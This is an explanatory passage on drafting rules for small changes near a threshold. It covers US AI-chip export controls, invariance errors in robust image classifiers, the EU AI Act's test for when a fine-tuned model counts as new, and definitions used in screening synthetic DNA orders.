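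The third tool is a letter telling one company that it needs a licence, which exporters call an "is informed" letter. The bureau decides when to impose the requirement, which can bind the company on the day it hears of it, and other companies may learn of it only from the news. The government used this power in April 2025. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that officials told it on 9 April that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered "any other circuits" achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

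Nvidia had built the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule, which measured how fast a chip calculates. The H20 calculates far more slowly than the H100, but it has more memory and can read it faster, which is useful when running a trained model to answer users. The April 2025 letter used measures of how fast a chip moves data, on which the H20 was strong. These included the speed of data exchange between chips, which the bureau had dropped from the thresholds in October 2023.

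The clause about other circuits is clearer than the "roughly equivalent" clause of 2022, because it covers whatever equals or exceeds a stated chip on a stated feature. The phrase about a combination is harder to apply, because a company needs to know how to add one kind of bandwidth to the other. Fortune (2025) reports that the new controls also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, and equivalents of it and of Nvidia's chip. Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion, not from a fine but because it had committed itself to a product that it could no longer sell to its intended customers.

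### Who owns the buyer

A small change can also be made to the buyer instead of the chip. The bureau's Entity List names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. A listing traditionally did not cover the named company's legally separate subsidiaries, so buying through a new subsidiary could avoid a licence requirement, just as lowering a chip's data rate could.

On 30 September 2025 the bureau published a rule extending these listings to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Their shares are added together, so the rule covers a buyer if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent. This is a named-alteration clause that uses the listed owner as its baseline and disregards the subsidiary's status as a separate legal person.

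The rule does not require anyone to judge similarity, but the exporter has to find out who owns its customer, sometimes through several layers of companies in countries with poor records. It also covers too much, because a subsidiary that makes something harmless faces the same restrictions as its parent. Companies with listed ownership just below 50 per cent still fall outside the rule, so the bureau treated significant minority ownership as a red flag that required the exporter to make further checks.

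The rule was in force for only six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. As of December 2026 the rule is still suspended, and exporters cannot know whether it will return in January. The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips, because the 2023 controls already depend partly on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

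### From the H20 to the H200

The government also changed its mind about the H20. In July 2025, three months after the letter, it signalled that it might allow sales in China as part of the same truce, according to Fortune (2025).

In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the score at which a chip needs a licence. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licences for such chips and began to consider applications case by case. To qualify, a chip had to score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Other conditions included testing the chips in the United States and limiting sales to China to half the volume sold to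 American customers.

The threshold of 4,800 still determined who had to apply for a licence, but companies could no longer infer much from it about whether they would get one. The government might now license a chip that it would have refused in 2023.

Some members of Congress wanted to limit this discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China in roughly the way it can block major arms sales. The same month the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over the internet.

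The bureau issued a separate rule on remote use in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing circumvention through data centres in third countries. A Chinese company that rents time on a chip abroad can run the same calculations as it could on a chip at home. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on, though this requirement excludes qualifying American-owned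 customers.

An earlier rule already required chip manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips belonged in the most restricted category. The November rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the bureau has neither approved nor authorised the chip's designer. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, as a taxpayer does under Part IVA. This saves officials from having to establish what each chip can do, but it delays some harmless chips. The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

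### A fixed line or official discretion

The chip industry's case for a definite line begins with the idea that a limit on performance implies that chips below it are acceptable to export. The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, an opinion article, makes this argument. On this view, if officials object to those chips, they have put the limit in the wrong place. Nvidia can fairly say that it built what the rules implied was acceptable. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) notes that the company had explicitly designed the H20 line to comply with earlier curbs.

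Companies that do not make AI chips have reasons to want clarity too. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that other firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse legitimate sales as a precaution. The bureau rejected this complaint but simplified the rule anyway. Another commenter warned that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American components. Commenters also argued that sales in China pay for research that keeps American firms ahead, so a poorly targeted control could weaken the lead it was meant to protect.

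China once provided as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, but its share had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage by early 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In November 2026, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). American rules are only partly responsible, since the Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's total revenue still doubled over the year, so losing Chinese sales has not visibly damaged its ability to pay for research.

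The security argument for discretion is that designers can aim just below a published limit, and buyers can stock up before an announced rule takes effect. When commenters asked for longer delays before new rules took effect, the bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. A fixed limit also becomes outdated as engineers find new ways to get more from a chip. Officials could not easily have listed in 2022 every feature that would matter for AI in 2025, and designers could keep performance high on any measure the rules left out. After each new limit, a product appeared just below it, as with Deacero's wire rod.

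This is a good argument for having the power to act quickly, but the record does not show officials doing so. A letter can take effect the day it arrives, yet the H20 had been on the market for more than a year when the government sent one, because officials were slow to decide what to do. Discretion also allowed the government to relax controls for reasons other than security. It told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and by July it was prepared to allow sales as part of a trade truce. The truce may have been worth it, but it meant that the trade talks were a better guide to the next decision than the chip's specifications.

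The notification band of 2023 seems a better compromise than Raimondo's warning. Companies could see in advance which chips it covered, and officials could examine each one before it shipped without banning them all. But it only helped with chips inside the band, and the H20 scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lower-density part of the band began.

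## Measuring a small change: robust image classifiers and modified AI models

The export rules for AI chips have relied at different times on processing score, data rate, density and memory bandwidth, because no single number captures how useful a chip is for AI. A counterfactual clause with a fixed margin needs such a number. Research on image classifiers shows what can happen when the number is a poor measure. There, a computer can calculate exactly how far an altered image is from the original, and people can say whether the picture still shows the same thing.

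### Two errors about a handwritten 3

MNIST is a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, in which each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. Because adversarial examples can fool an ordinary classifier, researchers often train one to give the same answer for every image within some margin of the original. A common distance measure is the largest change to any single pixel. With a margin of 0.4, the classifier should label an image as a 3 if every pixel is within 0.4 of the same pixel in a known 3. This rule has the same form as the town's extended drone ban, with known 3s as the listed items.

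*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two errors that such a classifier can make. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for an image x, and O(x) the answer people give. Suppose both are right about x, and x′ is an altered version of x within the margin.

- A *sensitivity* error is a reaction to a change that does not matter: f(x′) differs from f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
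- An *invariance* error is a failure to react to a change that does matter: f(x′) = f(x), although people now see a different digit.

In a ban, a sensitivity error lets a minimal edit escape, and an invariance error is over-inclusion.

The team tested a classifier with a *certified guarantee*, a mathematical proof that its decision stays the same under any change of a stated kind and size. For 87 per cent of the test images, the proof covered all changes within 0.4. The team made 100 altered images automatically and 50 by hand, all within that limit, and asked 40 people which digits they saw. The classifier's answers matched people's on about 60 per cent of the automatic images (the paper gives both 60 and 63) and on 12 per cent of the hand-made ones, which is about as often as guessing among ten digits would.

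The proof was correct, but the classifier's designers had wrongly assumed that no change within 0.4 could turn one digit into another. The classifier kept the original answer on 96 of the 100 automatic images, as the designers intended, but on 37 of them people no longer saw the original digit. People's answers were a reliable standard, since they all agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images.

A margin of 0.4 is generous, but the problem also appeared at 0.3. The figures below, from the same paper, show how often three classifiers correctly classified images altered within that margin.

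| Classifier | Right when the change was meant to leave the digit alone | Right when people saw a new digit |
|---|---:|---:|
| No robustness training | 0% | 33% |
| Trained to ignore changes up to 0.3 | 92% | 0% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 77% | 0% |

The last column is based on few images, because people changed their answer on only about a fifth of the automatic ones. But the pattern held when the team trained a series of classifiers with margins from 0 to 0.4. Classifiers trained with wider margins more often failed to change their answer when the digit had changed. Even those trained with a margin below 0.1 made this error more often than classifiers with no robustness training.

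Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, with few or none of the in-between shapes that would expose an invariance error. Similarly, a town that tests a wide margin on the drones already in its shops may find no mistakes, because hardly any of them weigh between 240 and 249 grams yet.

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to such changes, though they concede that it can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They expect the same trade-off for photographs. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by the same measured amount as random speckle that nobody would notice. A classifier built to ignore all changes of that size would therefore also ignore the replacement of the goldfinch.

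### A perfect measure would make the list unnecessary

The largest change to any one pixel is a crude measure of how much two pictures differ, so a better measure would be useful. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure *aligned* if every item is closer to everything in its own class than to anything in a different class. They state in Lemma 4 that constructing an aligned measure is as hard as constructing a classifier that never makes a mistake.

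To prove this, suppose someone has an aligned measure. They pick one example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 3, the example 3 must be nearer than the other nine, by the definition of alignment. The same holds for every other digit, so the label is always right. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect classifier. They can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives both the same label and 1 if it doesn't, and this measure is aligned.

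If the ten digits are replaced with two classes, "worth regulating" and "harmless", an official with an aligned measure of similarity could decide every case by comparing the new thing with one dangerous example and one harmless one, and would not need a list. But to build the measure, the drafter would first have to know which things are dangerous, and the list exists because nobody could say that in general. Writing "small" or "similar" into a clause doesn't supply this knowledge, so someone still has to, either when choosing the measure or when deciding each case.

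However, a rule-maker needs much less than an aligned measure. Suppose that all wire rod from 4 mm up to 19 mm is worth covering. Difference in diameter is then not an aligned measure, because a 4.2 mm rod is much closer to a harmless 3.8 mm rod than to an 18 mm rod, which is also worth covering. Yet extending the order's lower limit of 5.00 mm down by a margin of 1 mm gives the right answer for every thin rod. The measure only has to work near that limit, and the order's description fixes most of the rod's other features.

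A small change is harder to measure when a thing can change in many ways at once. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and chemists disagree about how to compare two molecules. Guard models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe for another model, can change their answer when someone rewords a prompt. It helps to know in advance that some changes are harmless. When the team also trained classifiers on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the classifiers agreed with people more often about altered digits. This is like adding a few named alterations to a general margin. But with large margins, these classifiers still did worse than one with no robustness training.

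How much a rough measure matters also depends on who has a reason to exploit its mistakes. The 12 per cent figure comes from images that a researcher altered on purpose to produce an invariance error. Hardly anyone would design a harmless product so that a ban wrongly covers it, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a ban with a rough margin would cover harmless goods. It is more relevant when people want to stay in the listed class. If a rule lets an approved product keep its approval after a small change, the maker gains whenever an important change counts as small.

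### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Classifiers trained to ignore small changes tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports this for medical images. Doubling the margin from 4/255 to 8/255 of the brightness range lowered accuracy slightly further. Classifiers trained only on the features that robust classifiers ignore still did well above chance, so those features contain real information.

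*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, examines how much robustness a classifier can gain by giving up some accuracy on ordinary items. Giving up very little makes no real difference. Over a middle range, giving up more accuracy increases robustness, but beyond that range it adds nothing. For some margins, no classifier can achieve both the best guaranteed performance on ordinary items and the best on altered ones. The guarantees concern the hardest problems in a broad class, so a particular task may be easier.

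A classifier's design also affects how strongly it reacts to small changes. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) works out when one type of classifier reacts more strongly than another type that measures the distance to a reference point. The title refers to the trade-off between telling classes apart and resisting small changes.

If these results carry over to rules, a town that wants its ban to withstand minimal edits should expect to misjudge some drones that nobody altered. Milli and colleagues similarly showed that a stricter cutoff burdens people who deserved to pass.

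### When a modified model counts as a new one

The European Union has to decide how much someone can change an AI model before it becomes a different model. Its AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, such as a large language model that can handle many kinds of task, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

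Many companies modify such models rather than build their own, often by *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on additional data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain why this concerns regulators. A modifier can make a model more capable or weaken its developer's safety features, and may do either unintentionally. But there are a great many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, and putting duties on all of them could stifle useful work.

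Under the Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place a provider's duties on modifiers only when they have significantly changed how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Unlike the clauses on steel and drugs, this test favours people who stay close to the baseline, because they take on no new duties.

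Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. A modifier who uses more than a third of that, 2 × 10²⁵, becomes a provider. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. For this model, which has systemic risk, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a sixth of what it was. The same modification, using 10²⁵ calculations, would therefore make someone a provider only if they couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, which gives modifiers a good reason to ask for it.

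The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computation. With a fixed threshold, anyone modifying a large model would reach it sooner than someone making the same kind of change to a smaller one. The Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but prefers it because it is a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily.

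The result also depends on who makes the change. When the original provider develops its model further, the Commission treats it as the same model throughout its life, however much computation the provider uses. The provider's existing duties, including keeping its documentation up to date, narrow the gap this leaves. The guidelines do not fully settle what makes a model new. The law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) calls their answers "partial" and asks whether a provider that changes an older model could lose the extra time the Act allows for models already on sale before August 2025.

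The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission promises to assess each case individually, so the one-third figure is only a guide and not a safe harbour. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, which supervises providers for the Commission, prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails.

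### What a third of the computation can miss

The Commission deliberately set the threshold high and expects few modifications to reach it at present. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson as saying that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The more likely mistake is therefore an invariance error, in which someone makes a modification that matters but takes on no duties as a provider.

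Fine-tuning can change important behaviour in ways that a count of calculations doesn't measure. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. The test also covers only training. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it uses more computation to answer, but, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, the Act's thresholds don't address computation used after training.

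Below the threshold, the original provider seems to remain responsible for the modified model. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers this from the guidelines, with an exception when the modifier sells the model under its own name. This would make sense if the provider could foresee what modest fine-tuning would do. One reason the Commission gives for shifting responsibility to the modifier above the threshold is that changes in systemic risk are difficult to foresee.

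But there may be no such difference between large and small modifications. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that limits in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. An image classifier can come with a certified guarantee for a stated margin, even if the margin is badly chosen, but nobody can yet offer such a guarantee for fine-tuning.

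### Comparing what two models do

Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. In their view, there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They propose measures of how much a model's behaviour has changed and a way to test those measures, but they report no experiments. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

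Their preferred method is to test both models on tasks of graded difficulty and give each a *capability profile*, a set of scores in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the two profiles can be calculated in several ways. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes in all four scores, whether gains or losses, and the L∞ distance is the size of the largest change. Two invented modifications show the difference.

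| Change in the four scores | L1 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 1 |
| +3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |

The first modification is larger by L1, and the second is larger by L∞. A regulator worried about a sudden leap in one dangerous ability would want L∞, although it gives only a small distance for the broad improvement in the first row. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it counts changes in every domain and because successive changes in the same direction add up. If five updates each raise one score by 1, the final model is at distance 5 from the original. Adding up changes this way helps only if the regulator compares each version with the original rather than with the previous version.

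Their alternative is to compare the two models' answers question by question, using a measure called CAPA. It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, with 0 as the level for two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose the original and modified models each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models with that accuracy would agree about 65 per cent of the time. If these two agree 90 per cent of the time, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect a change in confidence even when the chosen answer stays the same.

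Each method can miss differences that the other detects. Two models may have the same profile but get different questions right, which only CAPA would reveal. If a modified model does much better on the hardest questions but answers all the others as before, CAPA could remain high while the profile would show a new level of ability. CAPA also depends heavily on which questions the testers choose, and its standard form requires multiple-choice questions.

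A more serious gap for regulators is that capability profiles measure what a model can do but not its *propensities*, or what it tends to do. Fine-tuning that removed a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests might leave its abilities unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's risk can change in this way and suggest adding propensities to the profile, but leave this for future work. The drop in urgent-care recommendations could go unnoticed for the same reason, because a model may still be able to recognise when a patient needs a doctor but say so less often.

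### Measuring the modification instead

Testing two models thoroughly takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that describe the modification itself. These include the computation and data it used, and its strength, such as how many of the model's parameters it changed. The Commission's one-third test is one such proxy.

None of the proxies works equally well for every type of modification. Storing a model's parameters with less numerical precision, for example, can change its behaviour, but the study lists only the strength of that change as a suitable measure, not its cost or computation. Some fine-tuning methods achieve a similar effect with much less computation than others. Removing a skill from a model is also far easier than adding one, so the same amount of computation can have very different effects depending on its purpose.

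The study proposes experiments to test which proxies work. Researchers would take one method of modification, vary its strength across several models, and record how much each model's capability profile changed. If a proxy predicted the change well, regulators could translate a threshold for behaviour into a threshold for the proxy. The Commission instead relies on the "expectation" that a modification using a third of the original computation will produce a significant change. This may well be right, but it gives no estimate of how much a modification using a tenth would change a model.

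A good proxy may still fail to predict how an individual model behaves. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), one version of a fine-tuned model does not describe the next version the same recipe produces. The paper also found that, for recipes like those it studied, a full audit took only minutes to hours of computation, and that access to the model was the bigger obstacle. Since audits are this quick, regulators could use computation to decide which modifications to examine first, then test what those models do. This would be much harder for the broad capability profiles of a large general-purpose model than for one known type of failure.

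### A baseline that covers only one system

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk AI *systems*, such as software that ranks job applicants. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider described and assessed beforehand don't count, so each provider in effect writes a named-alteration clause for its own product. Most of these rules will not apply until December 2027.

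This test uses the original assessment as a definite baseline, which general-purpose systems usually lack. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how broadly to write that assessment. A broad one lets them make more changes later without a new assessment.

Even a careful comparison of one system with its own baseline can miss effects on other systems. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk from an operation. A second system uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it with data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update falls within the changes the maker had planned,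 but it slightly alters what the risk scores mean. The ward system may then become worse at spotting patients in trouble, although nobody has changed it.

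## Screening lists for synthetic DNA orders

Regulators who want to know what a modified AI model will do often have to rely on something easier to measure, such as the computation used to make it. Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. Software can quickly compare the sequence a laboratory orders with the DNA of a known dangerous organism, but finding out what the molecule would do in a living cell may take years of experiments.

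Nearly all synthetic DNA orders are for ordinary research, but someone could use one to build a dangerous virus or toxin. Suppliers therefore check orders for *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA (or RNA, a related molecule) that warrant questions before shipping. Drafters have defined the term by named organism, by similarity to those organisms, and by biological function.

### What happens to an order

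The US Department of Health and Human Services describes the procedure in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The supplier confirms who the customer is and compares the ordered sequence with a database. If it finds a sequence of concern, it tells the customer and looks for evidence of a legitimate purpose, such as the planned use, the customer's employer, the name of a biosafety officer or a record of published work. If it still can't confirm a legitimate purpose, it should refuse the order and contact the government. It should also keep records of orders containing sequences of concern for at least three years.

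Many flagged orders are legitimate, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need DNA from dangerous organisms, so a flag is a reason to ask questions. Over-inclusion does less harm here than in drug law, where a chemist whose product turns out to be an analogue may go to prison, because a wrongly flagged order means only paperwork and a delay for the biologist.

### Names, similarity and function

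The simplest definition is a list of names. The United States already had two usable lists: the select agents list, which controls who may hold certain microbes and toxins, and the Commerce Control List, which controls exports and also covers AI chips. Both are public, so suppliers can easily find out which organisms count. But customers order stretches of DNA rather than whole organisms, and suppliers can't tell from a name which stretches matter. A listed bacterium shares many genes for routine jobs, such as copying its DNA, with harmless relatives. A supplier could flag all of these genes with little expert judgement, but this would raise a great many alarms.

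In its 2023 guidance, HHS combined the lists with a similarity test. A sequence is of concern if it is a "Best Match" to one from a listed agent, meaning roughly that it resembles that sequence more closely than any other on record. This is a counterfactual clause without a fixed margin. The software classifies a sequence by its nearest known match, much as the classifier in the proof of Lemma 4 labelled a digit by its nearest example. HHS exempted sequences also found in an unregulated organism, which excludes many of the routine genes.

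Suppliers can tell fairly well which orders the similarity test will flag, because they can run the comparison themselves. The test still produces false alarms, since a gene can be distinctive of a dangerous organism without contributing to the danger. Someone trained in biology then has to review the software's matches and decide whether to question the customer.

A sequence's function is closer to what regulators care about. HHS also recommended that, as soon as practical, suppliers treat sequences "known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity" as of concern, whether or not they come from a listed agent. This resembles a purpose test. It could clear a harmless gene from a listed organism and flag a harmful one from an unlisted organism.

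The functional definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing what a sequence does. HHS would rely on published experiments where they exist, and otherwise on *homology*, a resemblance to a sequence whose function has been verified. So the functional definition depends on similarity too, at least for sequences that nobody has tested. It also gives suppliers the least notice of what it covers. Signature Science, a company that works on screening, notes in *Supporting the Development of Biosecurity Best Practices in a Changing Regulatory Environment* that no government-approved public dataset of sequences of concern existed when HHS made the change. Each supplier had to decide which functions to worry about, and HHS asked suppliers to write down their criteria.

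To keep screening manageable, *The Case for Limiting “Sequences of Concern”* proposes that suppliers presume a sequence harmless if it doesn't come from a virus and its function is unknown or hypothetical. For viral sequences, origin would remain an important guide. This would spare suppliers from investigating every unfamiliar gene, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks a gene is dangerous, and experts still disagree about which functions should count.

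In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned proteins had exposed a gap in screening. Horvitz (2026) notes in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that developers have since updated suppliers' tools.

Vague definitions also make it hard to tell how well any screening tool works. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a working group from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, had four tool developers screen sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. The group wanted to create a shared test set that would give a baseline for accuracy. Even a prototype is progress, since a similar effort for drug analogues reportedly failed.

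In *A Sensitivity Study for Interpreting Nucleic Acid Sequence Screening*, Gemler, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) assembled 141,651 synthetic sequences to study how ambiguities in the official texts affected screening results. They graded the sequences by risk, from regulated sequences through unregulated ones of concern to those of no risk. Drafters of other open similarity clauses could learn from this method, because a definition that software can apply can be tested on thousands of harmless cases before anyone has to obey it. Congress couldn't have tested the words "substantially similar" on a catalogue of drugs in 1986, because each answer would have needed a jury.

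### Eighty-five per cent of smallpox

Congress has put one numerical similarity clause about DNA into criminal law. A 2004 statute, 18 U.S.C. 175c, makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire or possess variola virus, which causes smallpox, without authority from the Secretary of HHS. The definition covers any virus that can give people smallpox. It also covers any derivative of variola major, one of the virus's two forms, that has more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence of either variola major or the other form, variola minor. The minimum prison sentence is 25 years.

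The first half of that definition tests function. The second is a counterfactual clause with variola as its baseline and a margin of 15 per cent. Meeting either half is enough, whereas most courts applying the Analogue Act require both structure and effect. A derivative that couldn't infect anyone would still count as variola virus if it kept enough of the sequence.

The statute doesn't explain how to calculate the figure. Suppose one copy of a 100-page book has lost ten pages, while another has all its pages but a misprint in every tenth letter. The first naturally counts as 90 per cent of the book, but the same figure could describe the second. A genome can differ from another in both ways at once, so two experts could report different percentages for the same virus without either making a mistake.

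Virologists noticed a more practical problem soon after the statute passed. Viruses in the smallpox family share much of their DNA, and the one used in the smallpox vaccine is so similar to variola that a careless reader might think the clause covered it. The best argument against that reading is that the clause covers only a "derivative" of variola major, and nobody made the vaccine virus from variola. But the statute doesn't define "derivative" either, and a researcher facing at least 25 years in prison would want more certainty.

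The Department of Justice received a formal request for its opinion on the definition's scope. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, thought that sequence similarity alone could not meaningfully define an organism. It recommended repealing the provision in 2006, but Congress kept it.

The knowledge requirement and HHS's power to authorise research offer some protection. Even so, the statute shows that a fixed margin can be vague when the method of measuring distance is undefined. A number added to the Analogue Act would be vague in the same way unless Congress also specified what chemists should count.

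### From advice to a condition of funding

The screening rules have changed more in legal force than in wording. HHS issued its first guidance in 2010 and used its definition as the starting point for the 2023 one, according to the department's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023). The 2010 and 2023 guidance only recommended screening, but many of the largest suppliers did it anyway, as the *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published by the trade magazine GEN, points out.

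In April 2024 the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* added a condition to federal funding for life sciences research. Laboratories would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the *benchtop synthesizers* that make it on site, only from companies that followed the framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The framework still defined sequences of concern by their best match to a listed agent. It exempted sequences *identical* to one in an unregulated organism, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

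Officials planned to widen the definition by 13 October 2026. They expected to draw on new evidence about which sequences contribute to disease and on better ways to recognise sequences "functionally equivalent" to those of concern, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also records. That phrase would create an open similarity clause, with similarity measured by function. The aim is sensible, but suppliers could not have applied the clause consistently without much more guidance.

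President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 interrupted this plan. It told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to the page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed that call in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and asked Congress for clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis outside federally funded research.

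Others wanted proof that suppliers' screening worked. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, recommended that from January 2026 federal grant recipients buy only from suppliers whose sequence screening had passed a third party's test. The government accepted the principle, but the White House did not release its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, until 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order.

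The new policy relies much less on suppliers' own assurances. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will write the standards and test the screening tools, and suppliers must screen their orders with a tool that has passed. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must normally block any job that a verified tool has not authorised. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes these duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

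NIST will also maintain the list and the algorithm that determine what counts as a sequence of concern. The earlier texts relied on a definition instead. NIST's approach is closer to the part of the Volcker Rule that lets agencies decide which other funds are similar. NIST can update the list in response to new science, and suppliers don't have to interpret words like "pathogenicity" for each order.

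The policy binds organisations that receive federal money for life sciences research, and it binds suppliers only if they want to sell to those organisations. An organisation that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government is phasing in the requirements, which take full effect in October 2027. The policy will then also supersede the relevant parts of the 2023 guidance, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an explanation for research institutions.

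No American law yet requires every supplier to screen orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no single biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the select agent programme. Two bipartisan bills of 2026, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could change this. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one bill that covers all suppliers and requires binding rules from the Department of Commerce within a year and a review every two years. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. They have a commercial reason to, since companies that screen carefully now compete with companies that don't.

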